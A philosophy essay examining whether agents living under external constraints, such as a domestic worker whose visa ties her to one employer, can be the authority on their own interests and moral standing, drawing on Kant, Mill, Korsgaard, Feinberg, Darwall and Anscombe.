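# Whether an Agent Under External Constraints Can Be the Authority on Its Own Interests and Moral Standing

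## The question, its terms and one example

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes individual autonomy as the capacity to be one's own person and to live by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own, free of manipulation and distorting outside forces. Most adults claim a kind of authority based on this capacity. They expect others to ask them what is good for them, let them choose their work and companions, and listen when they complain of bad treatment.

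A person's authority on their own interests and moral standing is easy to accept when they have money, papers and several places to go. It is harder to accept when they live under a threat, depend on somebody else for food or legal status, or have only bad options. Such people still say what is good for them, set themselves rules, and spend years on plans that may fail. When should their judgement be final, and on which questions? If any serious constraint removes a person's authority, the people with the least power lose theirs to whoever constrains or rescues them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* notes that people have classed members of oppressed groups, along with children and some people with cognitive disabilities, as non-autonomous for failing one criterion or another. But if constraint never matters, a choice made at gunpoint has as much authority as any other.

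### Four meanings of authority

The word "authority" covers four different things here, and people often offer an argument for one of them as if it supported another.

An agent has *evidential authority* when her judgement is strong evidence of what is good for her, though it may be wrong. For example, a patient who reports that new tablets leave her too dull to read has this authority over a doctor who has seen only her blood results.

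*Decisional authority* is an entitlement to decide, which others must respect even if the decision is a mistake. A man who spends his savings on a boat has this authority, although his sister, who has often seen him get seasick, can better predict whether he will enjoy it.

With *constitutive authority*, the agent's judgement makes something true and does not merely report it. Suppose a woman sets out to walk every street in her city. A year ago, reaching the last street would have done nothing for her. Now it is arguably an achievement and part of her good, and all that has changed is that she adopted the aim. (Philosophers dispute whether anyone has this power, and how far it goes.)

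An agent has *legislative authority* when she can create a duty by imposing it on herself. Anyone who tells a friend "I'll drive you to the airport" does this. It is much less clear whether an agent can do this alone, as in a private vow to stop drinking.

Someone can have one of these without the others. A four-year-old with earache is the best witness to the pain, but his parents still decide about the doctor. The boat buyer is the reverse case. John Stuart Mill (1859) relied on this distinction in the introductory chapter of *On Liberty*. He rejected paternalism, which is interfering with someone against their will for their own good. He held that a man's own good, physical or moral, never justifies compelling him. Other people who think a different course wiser for him may argue, persuade and even entreat, which would have little point if they could never be right, but they may not force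 him or punish him for refusing.

A person can also have constitutive authority without the right to decide. A boy who has set his heart on a complete collection of bottle caps may have made completing it good for him, but his parents may still forbid him to look for caps beside the motorway. Constitutive authority does provide a little evidence, since anyone who knows that he has adopted the aim knows something about what is good for him. But that evidence covers only the aim, and the woman walking every street may still be a very poor judge of whether her knees will stand it.

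As for legislative authority, a fifteen-year-old who promises to play in a friend's band on Saturday owes the friend at least an apology if he stays away, even though his parents decide whether he goes. A woman who promises someone a lift to the airport has a duty to drive whether or not the drive is good for her. An adult who is fully entitled to decide whether she drinks does not obviously come under a duty when she resolves to stop, because the same entitlement seems to let her change her mind.

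Every agent also has authority over herself in a further sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, only the agent can initiate her own actions, so she has to treat her own judgement about what to do as authoritative when she forms an intention. This holds even when the judgement is unwise, or is only a judgement that she should follow someone else's orders. A ruler, by contrast, can coherently doubt that her own power is legitimate. But *Personal Autonomy* also compares the agent to a political leader who stays in office without real power, because addiction or brainwashing can move a person while her authority over herself remains a formality. This kind of authority therefore does not establish any of the four kinds above. For example, a man whose friends are holding him back from a ledge also has to treat his own verdict as final when he makes up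 his mind, but this gives his friends no reason to let go.

### Interests, standing and two kinds of constraint

An agent's *interests* are what is good for it, whether or not the agent knows it. This definition leaves open whether an agent's good consists in pleasure, getting what it wants, or things such as health and friendship. An agent has *moral standing* if it counts morally in its own right, so that others can wrong it and it can make claims on them. Someone who scratches a parked car wrongs the owner, not the car. *Moral self-determination* is deciding for oneself which values and rules to live by.

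An agent can judge its own interests badly and still have moral standing. Infants are very bad judges of their interests, yet they can be wronged. Being the authority on one's own moral standing would be stranger than being the authority on one's interests. In the evidential sense, it would mean that an agent's testimony is good evidence that it is the sort of being others can wrong. In the constitutive sense, it would mean that an agent has moral standing because it claims to, which is a far bolder idea.

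An *external constraint* is anything outside the agent's will, such as a threat, a law, dependence or another's design, that limits its options or shapes its wants. The difference between these two effects matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related distinction between freedom, which concerns the ability to act without constraint (and, on some views, with enough resources to make one's desires effective), and autonomy, which concerns whether the desires that move a person are independent and authentically hers.

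Suppose a prisoner wants to go home. The wall limits what he can choose but has not changed what he wants. Now suppose a woman whose parents taught her from infancy that study is not for girls turns down a free university place at thirty. She has many options, and the doubt is about her preference. The remedies differ because unlocking the gate lets the prisoner leave, while the open place does not help the woman, at least not soon. The two effects can also combine, since a person who has had few options for long enough may stop wanting what she cannot have. Philosophers call a preference formed in response to limited options an *adaptive preference*.

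The usual definitions of autonomy leave the status of constrained people uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody reaches, from basic autonomy, the minimal status of being responsible, independent and able to speak for oneself. It holds that any plausible account must grant basic autonomy to most adults, but it excludes from this claim people with debilitating pathologies and people living in oppressive and constricting conditions. The second group includes many of the people whose authority is in question.

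### From cities to persons

The word *autonomia* combines the Greek words for "self" and "law". *Autonomy* (Dagger, 2001) reports that the Greeks typically used it of a self-governing political unit such as the city-state. *Thinking of Autonomy as Automatism* (Gerolemou, 2017) describes a scholarly dispute over the word's meaning in Thucydides, the historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. Bickerman and Ostwald thought it differed from *eleutheria* (freedom) and mostly described a weaker state trying to assert its independence. Figueira objected that it does not always mean a freedom granted from above, and that Athens and Sparta had no common definition. On his account, the Athenians considered a city autonomous if it supplied ships, kept its walls and paid no tribute. The Spartans understood autonomy as a city's own inalienable decision to live under its own laws, reconciled somehow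 with Spartan leadership. Under either definition, a city could be autonomous even if it had powerful neighbours.

The Greeks rarely called a person autonomous. The famous exception is Antigone, in Sophocles' play, who buries her brother against the order of Creon, the ruler of Thebes. The chorus calls her autonomous as she goes to her death. She is an odd precedent for the modern idea, because she follows a law she did not make. Gerolemou describes her as putting the unwritten laws of the gods above those of the state. Writers of the Renaissance and after revived the term for political communities. *Stoic Autonomy* (Cooper, 2003) records that it was also used in disputes over the independence of the reformed churches.

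Rousseau made the political idea available to moral philosophy in *The Social Contract* (1762), where he wrote that to follow appetite alone is slavery, while "obedience to a law which we prescribe to ourselves is liberty". He was speaking of citizens who make their laws together, and he accepted that the community may therefore compel a citizen who refuses to obey. In the same book he cites a maxim of civil right that a man is not bound by undertakings he makes to himself. Rousseau argued that the maxim does not release the citizen, because the citizen answers to the whole of which he is a part. The people as a whole has no other party to answer to. It is in the position of an individual who makes a contract with himself, so no fundamental law can bind it, not even the social contract. A person who makes a private resolution is in the same position.

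Immanuel Kant applied the idea to the individual will. According to Schneewind's *The Invention of Autonomy* (2012), he took the word "autonomy" from seventeenth- and eighteenth-century discussions of self-governing states. *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) defines autonomy of the will as the property by which the will "is a law to itself". Its opposite is heteronomy, in which the rule comes from some object the agent wants, so that she ought to do one thing only because she wills another. In this tradition, *self-legislation* means being bound by a law because one has, in some sense, given it to oneself. The law is universal, so an agent cannot legislate whatever she pleases. Kant also called autonomy the ground of the dignity of every rational nature, and so tied moral standing to the power to give oneself a law.

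Mill instead wanted each person to be free to plan his life to suit his own character, even foolishly, so long as he does not harm others. He wrote, "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." He based this on utility in the largest sense and declined to appeal to abstract right. He also limited it to people in the maturity of their faculties. That excluded children and whole societies he considered backward, for which he thought despotism legitimate if it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. People must therefore qualify for this sovereignty, and others decide whether they do.

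Philosophers today accordingly distinguish *moral autonomy*, the capacity to give oneself the moral law, from *personal autonomy*, the capacity to decide for oneself how to live in any matter, moral or not. Most work since the 1970s concerns personal autonomy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin began the current discussion by asking which decisions deserve protection from interference. They answered that decisions rooted in a person's own values and commitments do, whatever those values and commitments are. Claims to legislative authority descend mainly from Kant and claims to decisional authority mainly from Mill, which is one reason an argument for one tends not to establish the other. Joel Feinberg, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, counted four uses of "autonomy" even within the personal sense: a capacity for self-government,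 the actual condition of governing oneself, an ideal, and a set of rights. Someone under heavy constraint may keep the capacity and the rights but largely lack the condition.

### The case of Ines

Ines, an invented example, is a domestic worker whose visa lapses if she leaves her employer. She says that staying serves her interests. She has promised herself that she will stay three years, and she is saving to open a restaurant, which may fail. A support agency thinks she should leave.

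Ines's case involves all four kinds of authority. When she says that staying is good for her, she claims evidential authority, though the agency may believe that it knows better. If she has decisional authority, the agency must accept her staying even if it does know better. The restaurant raises the constitutive question, since its success may be good for her partly because she has made it her aim. Her promise, made with nobody else present, is an attempt at legislation. The visa rule narrows her options and may also have led her to want what it allows, though nobody could tell from these facts alone whether it has.

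Anyone judging the case would do well to start with Ines's moral standing. Her employer could in principle withhold it if it depends on other people's recognition, but not if it rests on her own claim or on facts about her. The next questions are whether she can bind herself by a moral law she gives herself, and then whether a three-year promise holds when the only person she made it to is free to cancel it. If the promise holds, it gives her a reason to stay that is independent of her interests, and the judge needs to know this before weighing them.

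It only then becomes useful to ask how well Ines knows her own interests. The next question is how far to discount what she says or chooses, first because the visa rule affects her choice and then because it may have changed what she wants. The restaurant has to be considered after these questions, because it is a gamble that depends partly on whether she will keep saving and go through with it. The last question is whether the agency may overrule her. Its staff can argue with her if she is simply mistaken about her prospects, but she is the wrong person to argue with if the visa rule has in effect made the choice for her.

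## Whether moral standing comes from the agent, from others or from facts about it

Suppose Ines's employer withholds a month of her wages. A bystander can object that employers ought to pay what they agreed to pay. Ines can also object that the employer has wronged *her*, which is true only if she has moral standing. God or her society may have granted her that standing. She may have given it to herself, by valuing her own life or by speaking up for it. Or she may have it because of facts about her, such as that she can suffer and has plans, whatever anybody says. People in her position have the most to lose from a wrong account of where standing comes from, because they depend on others who would find it convenient if their complaints did not count.

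### Standing as a grant

Many kinds of status are granted, and moral standing could be too. Waldron (2009) notes that status is a legal conception and that dignity once went with rank, so that a king had one dignity and a bishop another. A man becomes a bishop only when a church makes him one, and he then has claims on people that he did not have before. Being a person with rights could be a rank of the same sort, which everyone now happens to hold.

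*Theological voluntarism* is the view that moral requirements depend on God's will. Robert Adams defends a version of it in *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999), identifying moral wrongness with being contrary to the commands of a loving God. He starts from the idea that obligation is social, since someone who fails in an obligation has typically let down another party, who can reasonably blame him. Human societies make demands of this kind, but they demand some terrible things and fail to demand some good ones, so their demands cannot fully account for moral obligation. The commands of a perfectly good God would bind everyone, even in their dealings with people whom every human society ignores. If Ines's standing came from such commands, neither her employer nor the immigration office could revoke it.

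Adams's theory is about obligation, however, and a command to treat Ines well does not automatically give her a claim. Feinberg (1970), in *The Nature and Value of Rights*, explains the gap using Hobbes's sovereign, who has a duty to treat his subjects well but owes it to God alone, so he can harm them but cannot wrong them. Feinberg compares him to a small boy who kicks his brother. The boy will happily apologise to the father who punishes him, but he hates apologising to his brother, because that would mean admitting he can wrong his brother as well as hurt him.

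A voluntarist about standing must therefore hold that God gives people claims against each other and doesn't merely issue orders about them. This is possible, since a life insurance policy gives the named beneficiary a right to the money even though the company promised her nothing. Feinberg considers treating marriage vows the same way, as promises made to God with the spouse as beneficiary, but finds this needlessly cumbersome.

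Recognition theories hold that other people grant moral standing. In Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), a self-conscious being exists as one only when another acknowledges it. Two such beings fight for acknowledgement until one submits to avoid death and becomes the other's bondsman. The winner is now acknowledged by someone whose judgement he does not respect, so the acknowledgement is worth little to him. Only mutual recognition would give either of them what he wanted. Axel Honneth developed the idea in *The Struggle for Recognition* (1992), where he connects love, legal respect and social esteem with self-confidence, self-respect and self-esteem respectively. On his account, people come to see themselves as bearers of rights by living among others who treat them that way. The best argument for extending this from self-understanding to moral standing is that a right is a position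 in a social practice. A man alone on an island cannot be a creditor, and perhaps he cannot hold rights either.

Recognition affects how people see themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it everyday wisdom that people find it hard to respect themselves if others do not respect them, and adds that unjust institutions can do devastating damage to self-respect. But this evidence is about a person's *sense* of her standing. If everyone treats a servant as furniture, she may stop thinking that she can complain, but it doesn't follow that she has nothing to complain about. She could complain about losing her self-respect, among other things. Honneth treats being denied recognition as an injury. If standing came entirely from recognition, it would be hard to say who was injured, since the person denied recognition would have no claim to it.

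### Standing as the agent's own doing

Christine Korsgaard's argument for the value of humanity begins with the agent. By "humanity" she means the capacity to choose ends for reasons. She set out the argument in "Kant's Formula of Humanity" (1986) and reworked it in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), where she argues from the identities under which people value themselves. The earlier version, applied to Ines and her restaurant, goes roughly as follows.

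1. Ines is saving for a restaurant, and since she does so for reasons, she takes the restaurant to be worth pursuing.
2. A restaurant is not good all by itself. It would be worth nothing in a world where nobody wanted to cook, eat or run a business, so its value depends on some condition outside it.
3. Her wanting it is not enough, because people can want something and decide on reflection that they have no reason to pursue it. What makes it worth pursuing is that she has chosen it rationally.
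4. She is therefore treating her own rational choice as something that can make ends good.
5. If she tries to explain this power by pointing to some further end that her choosing serves, the same question comes up about that end. The regress stops only at the capacity to choose, which she must treat as valuable without any further condition.
6. Other people have the same capacity, so she must treat theirs as valuable too.

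According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the self-regard in this Kantian argument is an unavoidable implication of using practical reason, not a contingent psychological fact. The argument extends to other people on the premise that the capacity for practical reason does not depend on anything particular to the person who has it.

Each of the last three steps has critics. Rae Langton, in "Objective and Unconditioned Value" (2007), objects that a thing can confer value without having any. A registrar, for example, can marry people while remaining single. Korsgaard can reply that the registrar's power comes from the law, so the regress continues past him, whereas rational choice doesn't get its power from anything else. But that would only make choice the last source of value, which need not be valuable itself.

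Another worry is that the argument establishes what Ines must *think* of herself, which might be false. A Kantian may answer that someone deciding what to do has no use for the thought "I must treat this as valuable, but it isn't". That answer works better for Ines than for her employer, who wants to know why her value should matter to him. Korsgaard's argument can start again from the employer's own choices, but he may say that it commits him to valuing only his own humanity. In perhaps the most disputed step of all, Korsgaard replies in *The Sources of Normativity* that reasons are public by nature, as the meanings of words are, so his humanity cannot be a source of reasons for him alone.

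Even if every step holds, the argument gives little support to the idea that Ines has standing because she claims it. On this argument, the employer owes her respect because of what his own valuing commits him to and because she has the same capacity as he does, so he would owe it even if she had never said anything.

John Rawls's phrase "self-authenticating sources of valid claims" seems to go further. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he uses it for the way citizens regard themselves, as people entitled to make claims on their institutions to advance their own idea of a good life. He contrasts them with slaves. A law may forbid maltreating slaves, but it rests on the claims of slaveholders or the general interests of society, never on claims that the slaves make. Ines is not in that position if she can ask for the right to change employers without first showing that her moving would help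 the economy. For Rawls, a citizen's claims do not have to start from somebody else's purposes. Making a claim is still not enough to make it valid, since the citizen's idea of a good life has to be compatible with the public conception of justice. Rawls is also describing how people in a democracy see themselves as citizens, not offering a theory of what gives any creature moral standing.

### Facts, and the position of a claimant

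If facts about an agent determine its moral standing, the simplest candidate is the fact that it has interests. A car has no good of its own, so nobody can be kind or cruel to it for its own sake. Ines does have a good of her own, and the facts that make the missing wages bad for her also explain why she, and not the bystander, is wronged. This account covers infants, who cannot set ends for reasons or claim anything, and people whom no community recognises.

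Others have based moral standing on more demanding facts. According to Buccola (2015), Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and became a leading abolitionist, believed that human beings have special moral worth because they can reason, understand morality, choose how to act, and see themselves as having a past, present and future. This view has clear appeal for someone whom the law counted as property, because no statute could take away his ability to reason.

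Basing moral standing on a demanding fact about people, such as their autonomy, also excludes those who lack it. Daventry (2020), in *Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate*, quotes Marilyn Friedman's warning that an over-demanding account of autonomy will lead people to regard more of their fellows as failures at personhood. Daventry argues that this worry gives no reason to prefer an undemanding theory of autonomy. But it does give a reason not to make standing depend on how autonomous a person is. If others can wrong a person simply because she has interests, she keeps her moral standing even when she is judged to lack autonomy.

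Interests alone may not fully account for moral standing. In Feinberg's imaginary Nowheresville, people look after each other's interests out of sympathy, and more reliably than real people do. They also recognise duties, including duties of charity and of obedience to the law. They think a good servant deserves a bonus, but only in the weak sense that it is fitting, so the servant has no complaint if the master forgets it. They make contracts, but they owe performance to God or a sovereign, never to each other. When two motorists collide, neither is accountable to the other. But nobody in Nowheresville claims anything as their due. Feinberg thinks this makes it morally defective, because it is claiming that allows people to look others in the eye and feel anyone's equal. He suggests that human dignity may simply be "the recognizable capacity to assert claims".

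Course notes from Pomona College record a teacher's proposal that Nowheresvillians could keep their self-respect by criticising people who break duties in ways that affect them. A student answered that someone who criticises stands up for the duty, whereas someone who makes a claim stands up for herself. That seems right, because the bystander can criticise Ines's employer just as well as Ines can.

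On Feinberg's analysis, standing does not depend on the act of claiming, although some of his sentences suggest that it does, such as his remark that claiming gives rights their special moral significance. He holds that to have a claim is to be *in a position* to claim, and that a person can be in that position without using it or knowing about it. She might keep quiet because she fears that the courts are corrupt. He also distinguishes claiming *that* something is so from making claim *to* a thing. Anyone can claim that an umbrella is yours, but only you or your representative can claim the umbrella. Making claim to something can have legal effects, as when a prospector stakes a claim to a mine, but even the prospector has to show that he has met conditions set by some rule. A highwayman who demands a purse has no claim to it. For Feinberg, a moral right is a claim that moral principles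 require others to recognise.

This creates a difficulty for his own example. Feinberg describes Nowheresville both as a place where people have no rights and as a place where they have no notion of rights, which are different things on his definition. If moral principles require recognition of a Nowheresvillian's claim, she has a right even though she has no notion of rights. Taking away the practice of claiming would then leave her standing intact, though she could not use it and would probably lose much of her self-respect.

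Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) gives a more detailed account of the ability to demand something. If a man is standing on your foot, you could point out that pain is bad and that he is well placed to stop some. That would be a reason for anyone who could help, and it doesn't depend on your authority. Or you could demand that he get off, which would give him a reason that presupposes your authority to make the demand and his accountability to you. Darwall argues that the ideas of authority, demand, accountability and this kind of reason all presuppose each other, and that nobody can derive them from facts about what is good or bad. He also argues that someone who makes a moral demand takes the other person to be able to accept it and hold himself to it, and so to have the same basic authority that she has.

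On this account, too, a person has the authority to make a demand before making it. If you are asleep when the man steps on your foot, he still wrongs you. Darwall treats moral requirements as demands that hold between members of a moral community whether or not anyone voices them. He requires members to have the competence to take part in such exchanges, which is a fact about a person. Infants lack it, and a defender of Darwall would naturally say that adults can make demands on their behalf. Feinberg likewise lets someone else make a claim in the holder's name. The two accounts challenge a theory that mentions only interests, because an interest does not by itself explain why Ines may *demand* her wages. But neither implies that she has standing only once she demands them.

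### Whether the grantor has reasons

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. The same question applies to anyone who is supposed to confer moral standing. Suppose God, the community or Ines herself confers standing on Ines but not on her employer's car. If the reason is some fact about her, such as that she can suffer or choose, then that fact seems to give her standing, and whoever confers it only recognizes it. If there is no reason, the choice is arbitrary, and the car could equally have been given standing.

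Adams has a reply to both halves. In his theory, God's commands are not arbitrary because they come from a loving God, and what is good does not depend on them. Finite things are good by resembling God, and persons resemble God in special ways. In an earlier paper, "A Modified Divine Command Theory of Ethical Wrongness" (1973), he accepted that disobeying a command to be cruel for cruelty's sake would not be wrong. So there are reasons for the commands, but Adams can deny that the reasons are sufficient without the commands. A reason for creating a status is different from the status itself. For example, a town council may have excellent reasons for a speed limit of 30 outside a school, but until it passes the limit, a driver going 35 has not broken one.

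That is a good reply, and it shows that the dilemma alone does not refute every theory of conferred standing. But the reply has trouble when the grantor overlooks someone. A driver who races past the school before the council has set a speed limit may already be endangering the children, and they can complain of that even without the specific number the council adds. Suppose a grantor had every reason to give a woman standing but forgot. If she could complain when somebody beat her, she had standing without the grant. If she could not, the beating wronged nobody, which is very hard to believe. A theist can answer that God overlooks no one, so the case never arises. Voluntarists of this kind will then agree with believers in fact-based standing about which actual people have it, but disagree about why.

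Communities often overlook people. Honneth addressed this problem in "Grounding Recognition" (2002), where he distinguished recognition that gives someone a new status from recognition that responds to qualities she already has. He favoured the responsive kind, but held that people need such recognition to make these qualities fully real in their lives. This keeps much of what is attractive in recognition theory, but gives up the claim that recognition is the source of standing. Darwall's *recognition respect* also responds to qualities a thing already has. Daventry explains it as a disposition to give something its proper weight in one's deliberations, and cites Robin Dillon's example of a climber who respects a mountain. She takes account of a danger that exists whether or not she respects it.

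If Ines grants her own moral standing, the test is whether she could have decided otherwise. If she grants it because she can choose and suffer, those reasons hold whether or not she notices them. If she needs no reason, she could withdraw the grant tomorrow on a whim. Korsgaard would reject both accounts, because she argues that Ines never decides to value her humanity. Ines is committed to valuing it as soon as she values anything, so there is no alternative that a reason would need to rule out.

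Schaab's *Kant on Autonomy of the Will* finds a similar structure in Kant. On Schaab's reading, the moral law requires people to act on principles that every rational being could will, and a person's autonomy makes her one of the beings whose willing counts. Schaab rejects the common reading that people deserve respect because autonomy is a precious property, since Kant would regard an action done for the sake of such a property as an action from inclination. Schaab's account needs neither someone to grant moral standing nor a separately valuable fact to ground it. Still, whether someone is a being whose willing counts is a fact about her that neither she nor anyone else decides.

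People who think that facts fix standing do not have to answer the test, because on their view no one grants standing. They still have to explain why the capacity to suffer, or to choose, should give anyone a claim, and at some point they will run out of explanations, as a theist does with God's goodness. In *Dignity and Rights*, Zylberman looks for a position between naturalism and conventionalism about dignity. This would suit readers who think that natural facts alone are not enough to ground dignity and that social practices are too easy to revoke.

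A more practical problem is that somebody has to judge which facts matter and whom they are true of, and the judges have often been people who benefited from denying others standing. The agent's own testimony is useful here. Feinberg notes that a person can "have a claim" in the sense of having enough of a case to deserve a hearing, even if the claim turns out to be invalid. Someone who argues that she counts usually shows that she can reason and that she cares how others treat her, and much the same is true if she sincerely argues that she does not count. The words alone are weak evidence, since they can be repeated without understanding.

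### What the deferential wife can give up

Thomas Hill's example of the deferential wife is a hard case for the view that agents define their own standing. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his job. She tends not to form interests and ideals of her own, and she ranks any she does form below his. She agrees that women are men's equals in mind and body, but she thinks a woman's proper role is to serve her family. She is glad and proud to do it, and she says that nobody is trampling on her rights.

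Garnett, in *Ghost-Written Lives*, also stipulates that the deferential wife is not acting under a threat of violence or a ruinous divorce, and is not making the best of bad options. He admits that this is unrealistic, but it separates her opinion of herself from the pressures that usually accompany such an opinion. How she acquired her wants is a further question, whether through a narrow upbringing or, as in philosophers' stories of artificial persons, through a designer. Hill (1991), in *Servility and self-respect*, found the case puzzling because her attitude seems morally wrong, yet if she sacrifices only her own interests, other people seem to have no right to complain. He also thought it absurd to say that someone could literally violate her own rights.

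If people defined their own moral standing, the wife would have given up most of hers. Suppose her husband reads her private letters aloud to amuse his guests. He could validly defend himself by saying that she has never thought her feelings mattered compared with his. Anyone could then become free to mistreat a person by first teaching her to think little of herself.

A follower of Korsgaard can avoid this result. The wife values her husband's comfort and thinks that serving him is worth doing well, so she is committed to valuing her capacity to make that judgment. She is mistaken about what her own choices imply. But then her standing does not depend on her opinion of it, and Hill describes her the same way. In *Self-respect reconsidered* (2012), he recalls suggesting that servile people fail to appreciate their equal basic rights, either because they don't know they are equals or because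 they value that status less than they should. This presupposes that they have those rights. *What's a Woman Worth?* describes the attitude she lacks as seeing oneself as having basic moral rights just because one is a person. Whether she is to blame for lacking it is a separate question, and *The Deferential Wife Revisited* (2010) rejects two arguments for absolving her.

She might reply that she knows her rights and chooses not to use them, as people often do. In Feinberg's example, if Nip has a claim against Tuck, Nip can insist on it, ignore it, or release Tuck from it. A woman who knows she has an equal say in where the family lives, and gives it up this once because her husband longs for the job, has released him from a duty to her and has done nothing servile. Garnett allows that a person may choose even a whole life of deference with full autonomy, although he thinks the life she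 chooses is less autonomous. So others may have to accept her decision to live like this, but they don't have to accept her view of what she is worth.

But someone can seem to waive a claim without doing so. A man who hands you an umbrella because he believes it is yours has not given you a present. Similarly, if the wife thinks that a woman *owes* her husband this service, she is only doing what she believes she must. One could find out by asking her whether she could refuse next time without doing wrong. If she says no, she has not waived her claim, because she does not believe she has one.

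Whether the wife could knowingly and permanently waive her moral standing depends on where it comes from. If it comes from facts about her, she can't waive it, because she can still suffer, make plans and feel humiliated after announcing that she no longer counts. If standing is a grant, the rules that confer it could also let her give it up, as the rules that make someone king let him abdicate. A king uses the powers of his office to leave it, so a waiver of standing isn't incoherent just because only someone with standing can make one. Someone who believes that standing is a grant therefore needs another reason for calling it inalienable, for example that God does not permit people to resign it.

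This leaves a range of cases between giving up one claim and giving up all of them. Ines can let her employer off the wages he owes her, and if she does so knowing that they are hers and that she could insist on them, he no longer owes them. She can do the same next month. But if she tells him that he may do whatever he likes with her from now on and that she will never have grounds to object, she is trying to give up complaints about acts that neither of them has yet imagined. He would be foolish to rely on this, because if he later hits her, he still wrongs her.

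## Whether a moral law can be given to oneself

An employer who wrongs Ines by keeping her wages has a duty to pay them, whether or not he cares about her. Kant thought such a duty could bind the employer only if it came from his own will, and that Ines's duties likewise came from hers. This seems to give each of them the broadest possible authority to make law, which raises the question of whether they have any say in what the law requires.

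### What Kant wanted to explain

Kant claims in the *Groundwork* that every earlier attempt to find the principle of morality had to fail. His predecessors saw that duty binds people to laws, but not that a human being is "subject only to his own and yet universal legislation". He thought that a law from any other source would need some interest to attract or compel people to obey it. Suppose the employer pays wages only because a labour inspector might call. His reason to pay lasts only as long as there are inspectors. If he pays because he fears God's punishment or likes to see Ines pleased, his reason lasts only as long as that feeling. Kant held that the employer ought to pay even if there are no more inspectors.

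This alone doesn't show that the law comes from the will. Schaab points out that W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century intuitionist, also believed that duties bind people whatever they want, and considered this part of the fundamental nature of the universe. Kant needs a further step, which Schaab finds in Kant's account of acting from duty. If one person helps a stranger out of sympathy and another does so out of duty, they do the same thing for the same purpose, yet Kant thinks that only the second action has moral worth. Its worth must therefore lie in the *maxim*, the principle on which the person acts. If no purpose or particular rule can recommend a maxim, all that is left to recommend it is that it could serve as a law for everybody. Kant's *categorical imperative* therefore requires people to act only on maxims that they can at the same time will to become universal laws.

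The employer's maxim might be to promise wages and then withhold them whenever he is short of money. He can't will that everyone act on it, because nobody would then work for a promise of wages, including his. He can find this out by reasoning, without consulting a statute or a priest, and this is at least part of what Kant means by calling the law his own. A follower of Ross will still doubt the step about moral worth. She can say that the dutiful helper responds to the stranger's need for help, which is a fact about the stranger and not about the form of a maxim.

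No visa rule can take away moral autonomy. Kant calls a will free if it can act independently of "alien causes", and Schaab, following Karl Ameriks, stresses that these include a person's own inclinations as well as force and manipulation by others. Ines's fear of deportation and her love of cooking are both alien causes. Kant also held that a free will and a will under moral laws are the same thing, so she is as autonomous as her employer. But moral autonomy has little to do with whether Ines lives as she in particular would like to.

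In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant divides the will into *Wille*, which is practical reason as lawgiver, and *Willkür*, the power to adopt maxims and act on them. When the employer keeps the money although he knows better, his *Willkür* adopts a maxim that breaks a law his own *Wille* has given. The division explains how a person can give a law and also disobey it. But Reath (1994) observes in *Legislating the Moral Law* that it doesn't explain on what grounds *Wille* lays down its laws. If there are no grounds, almost anything could become a moral principle, but if reason settles the matter in advance, it is unclear why anyone should call *Wille* a lawgiver.

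### Anscombe's objection and the paradox

Elizabeth Anscombe thought the idea of legislating for oneself absurd. In "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958), she wrote that legislation requires superior power in the legislator, which nobody has over herself. She compared the idea to calling each of a person's decisions a vote that always passes one to nil. In her view, making rules for one's own conduct may be admirable, but it isn't legislating.

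Alvarez and Ridley (2007), in *The Concept of Moral Obligation*, defend Anscombe and explain the difference between a law and a rule that someone makes for herself. A law gives people a reason to act that doesn't depend on the other reasons for and against the action. A rule that someone makes for herself has to stay open to correction by those other reasons, unless she made it arbitrarily. Suppose Ines makes it a rule never to lend money to relatives, and then her sister needs an operation. It would be silly of her not to reconsider. If a law prohibited such loans, the operation might be a reason to break it or to campaign against it, but the law would still apply.

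Anscombe's objection was part of a larger complaint that the special moral sense of "ought" came from belief in a divine lawgiver, and that people had kept the word after giving up the belief, as if the word "criminal" had survived the abolition of criminal law and courts. She recommended using words such as "unjust" instead. Ines could then say that it is unjust to keep her wages, which is already a reason to hand them over, and she would not need to add that it is also *morally wrong*.

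Korsgaard replies that there is a superior within the person. In *The Sources of Normativity*, she argues that people who reflect on what they are doing have a thinking self and an acting self, and that the acting self concedes the thinking self's right to govern. Alvarez and Ridley object that this doesn't fit Korsgaard's own explanation of obligation, on which "I am obliged to do this" has the force of "my judgement that it is right impels me to do this". If the thinking self judges and the acting self is obliged, the "I" and the "my" no longer refer to the same thing.

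One person can occupy two positions, so that objection isn't fatal. A mayor who signs a parking by-law can get a ticket under it. But she can make by-laws only because the town gave her the power. If she had invented the office herself, nobody, including her, would have to pay the fines. Kant saw a similar difficulty in the court of conscience. He wrote in *The Metaphysics of Morals* that it is absurd to picture the accused and the judge as the same person, since the prosecutor would always lose, and that people must therefore imagine someone else as judge. So Anscombe's critics have to explain where the thinking self gets its authority, and distinguishing two positions within one person does not explain this.

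Philosophers in the Hegelian tradition present the same point as a paradox. Suppose Ines lays down for herself the law that people must keep their promises. If some earlier norm requires her to lay down this law and not its opposite, then that norm is the real source of the obligation and her lawmaking adds nothing. If there is no such norm, her law is arbitrary, and she could just as well have made it a duty to break promises. It doesn't help to say that she gave herself the earlier norm too, because the same question applies to that norm, and she can't have been laying down norms forever. The dilemma resembles the one Socrates put about the gods and piety, with the agent in the place of the gods.

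O'Shea, in *A Law of One's Own*, notices that the paradox concerns both how to legislate and whether to legislate at all. If every reason comes from self-legislation, nobody can have a reason to start legislating.

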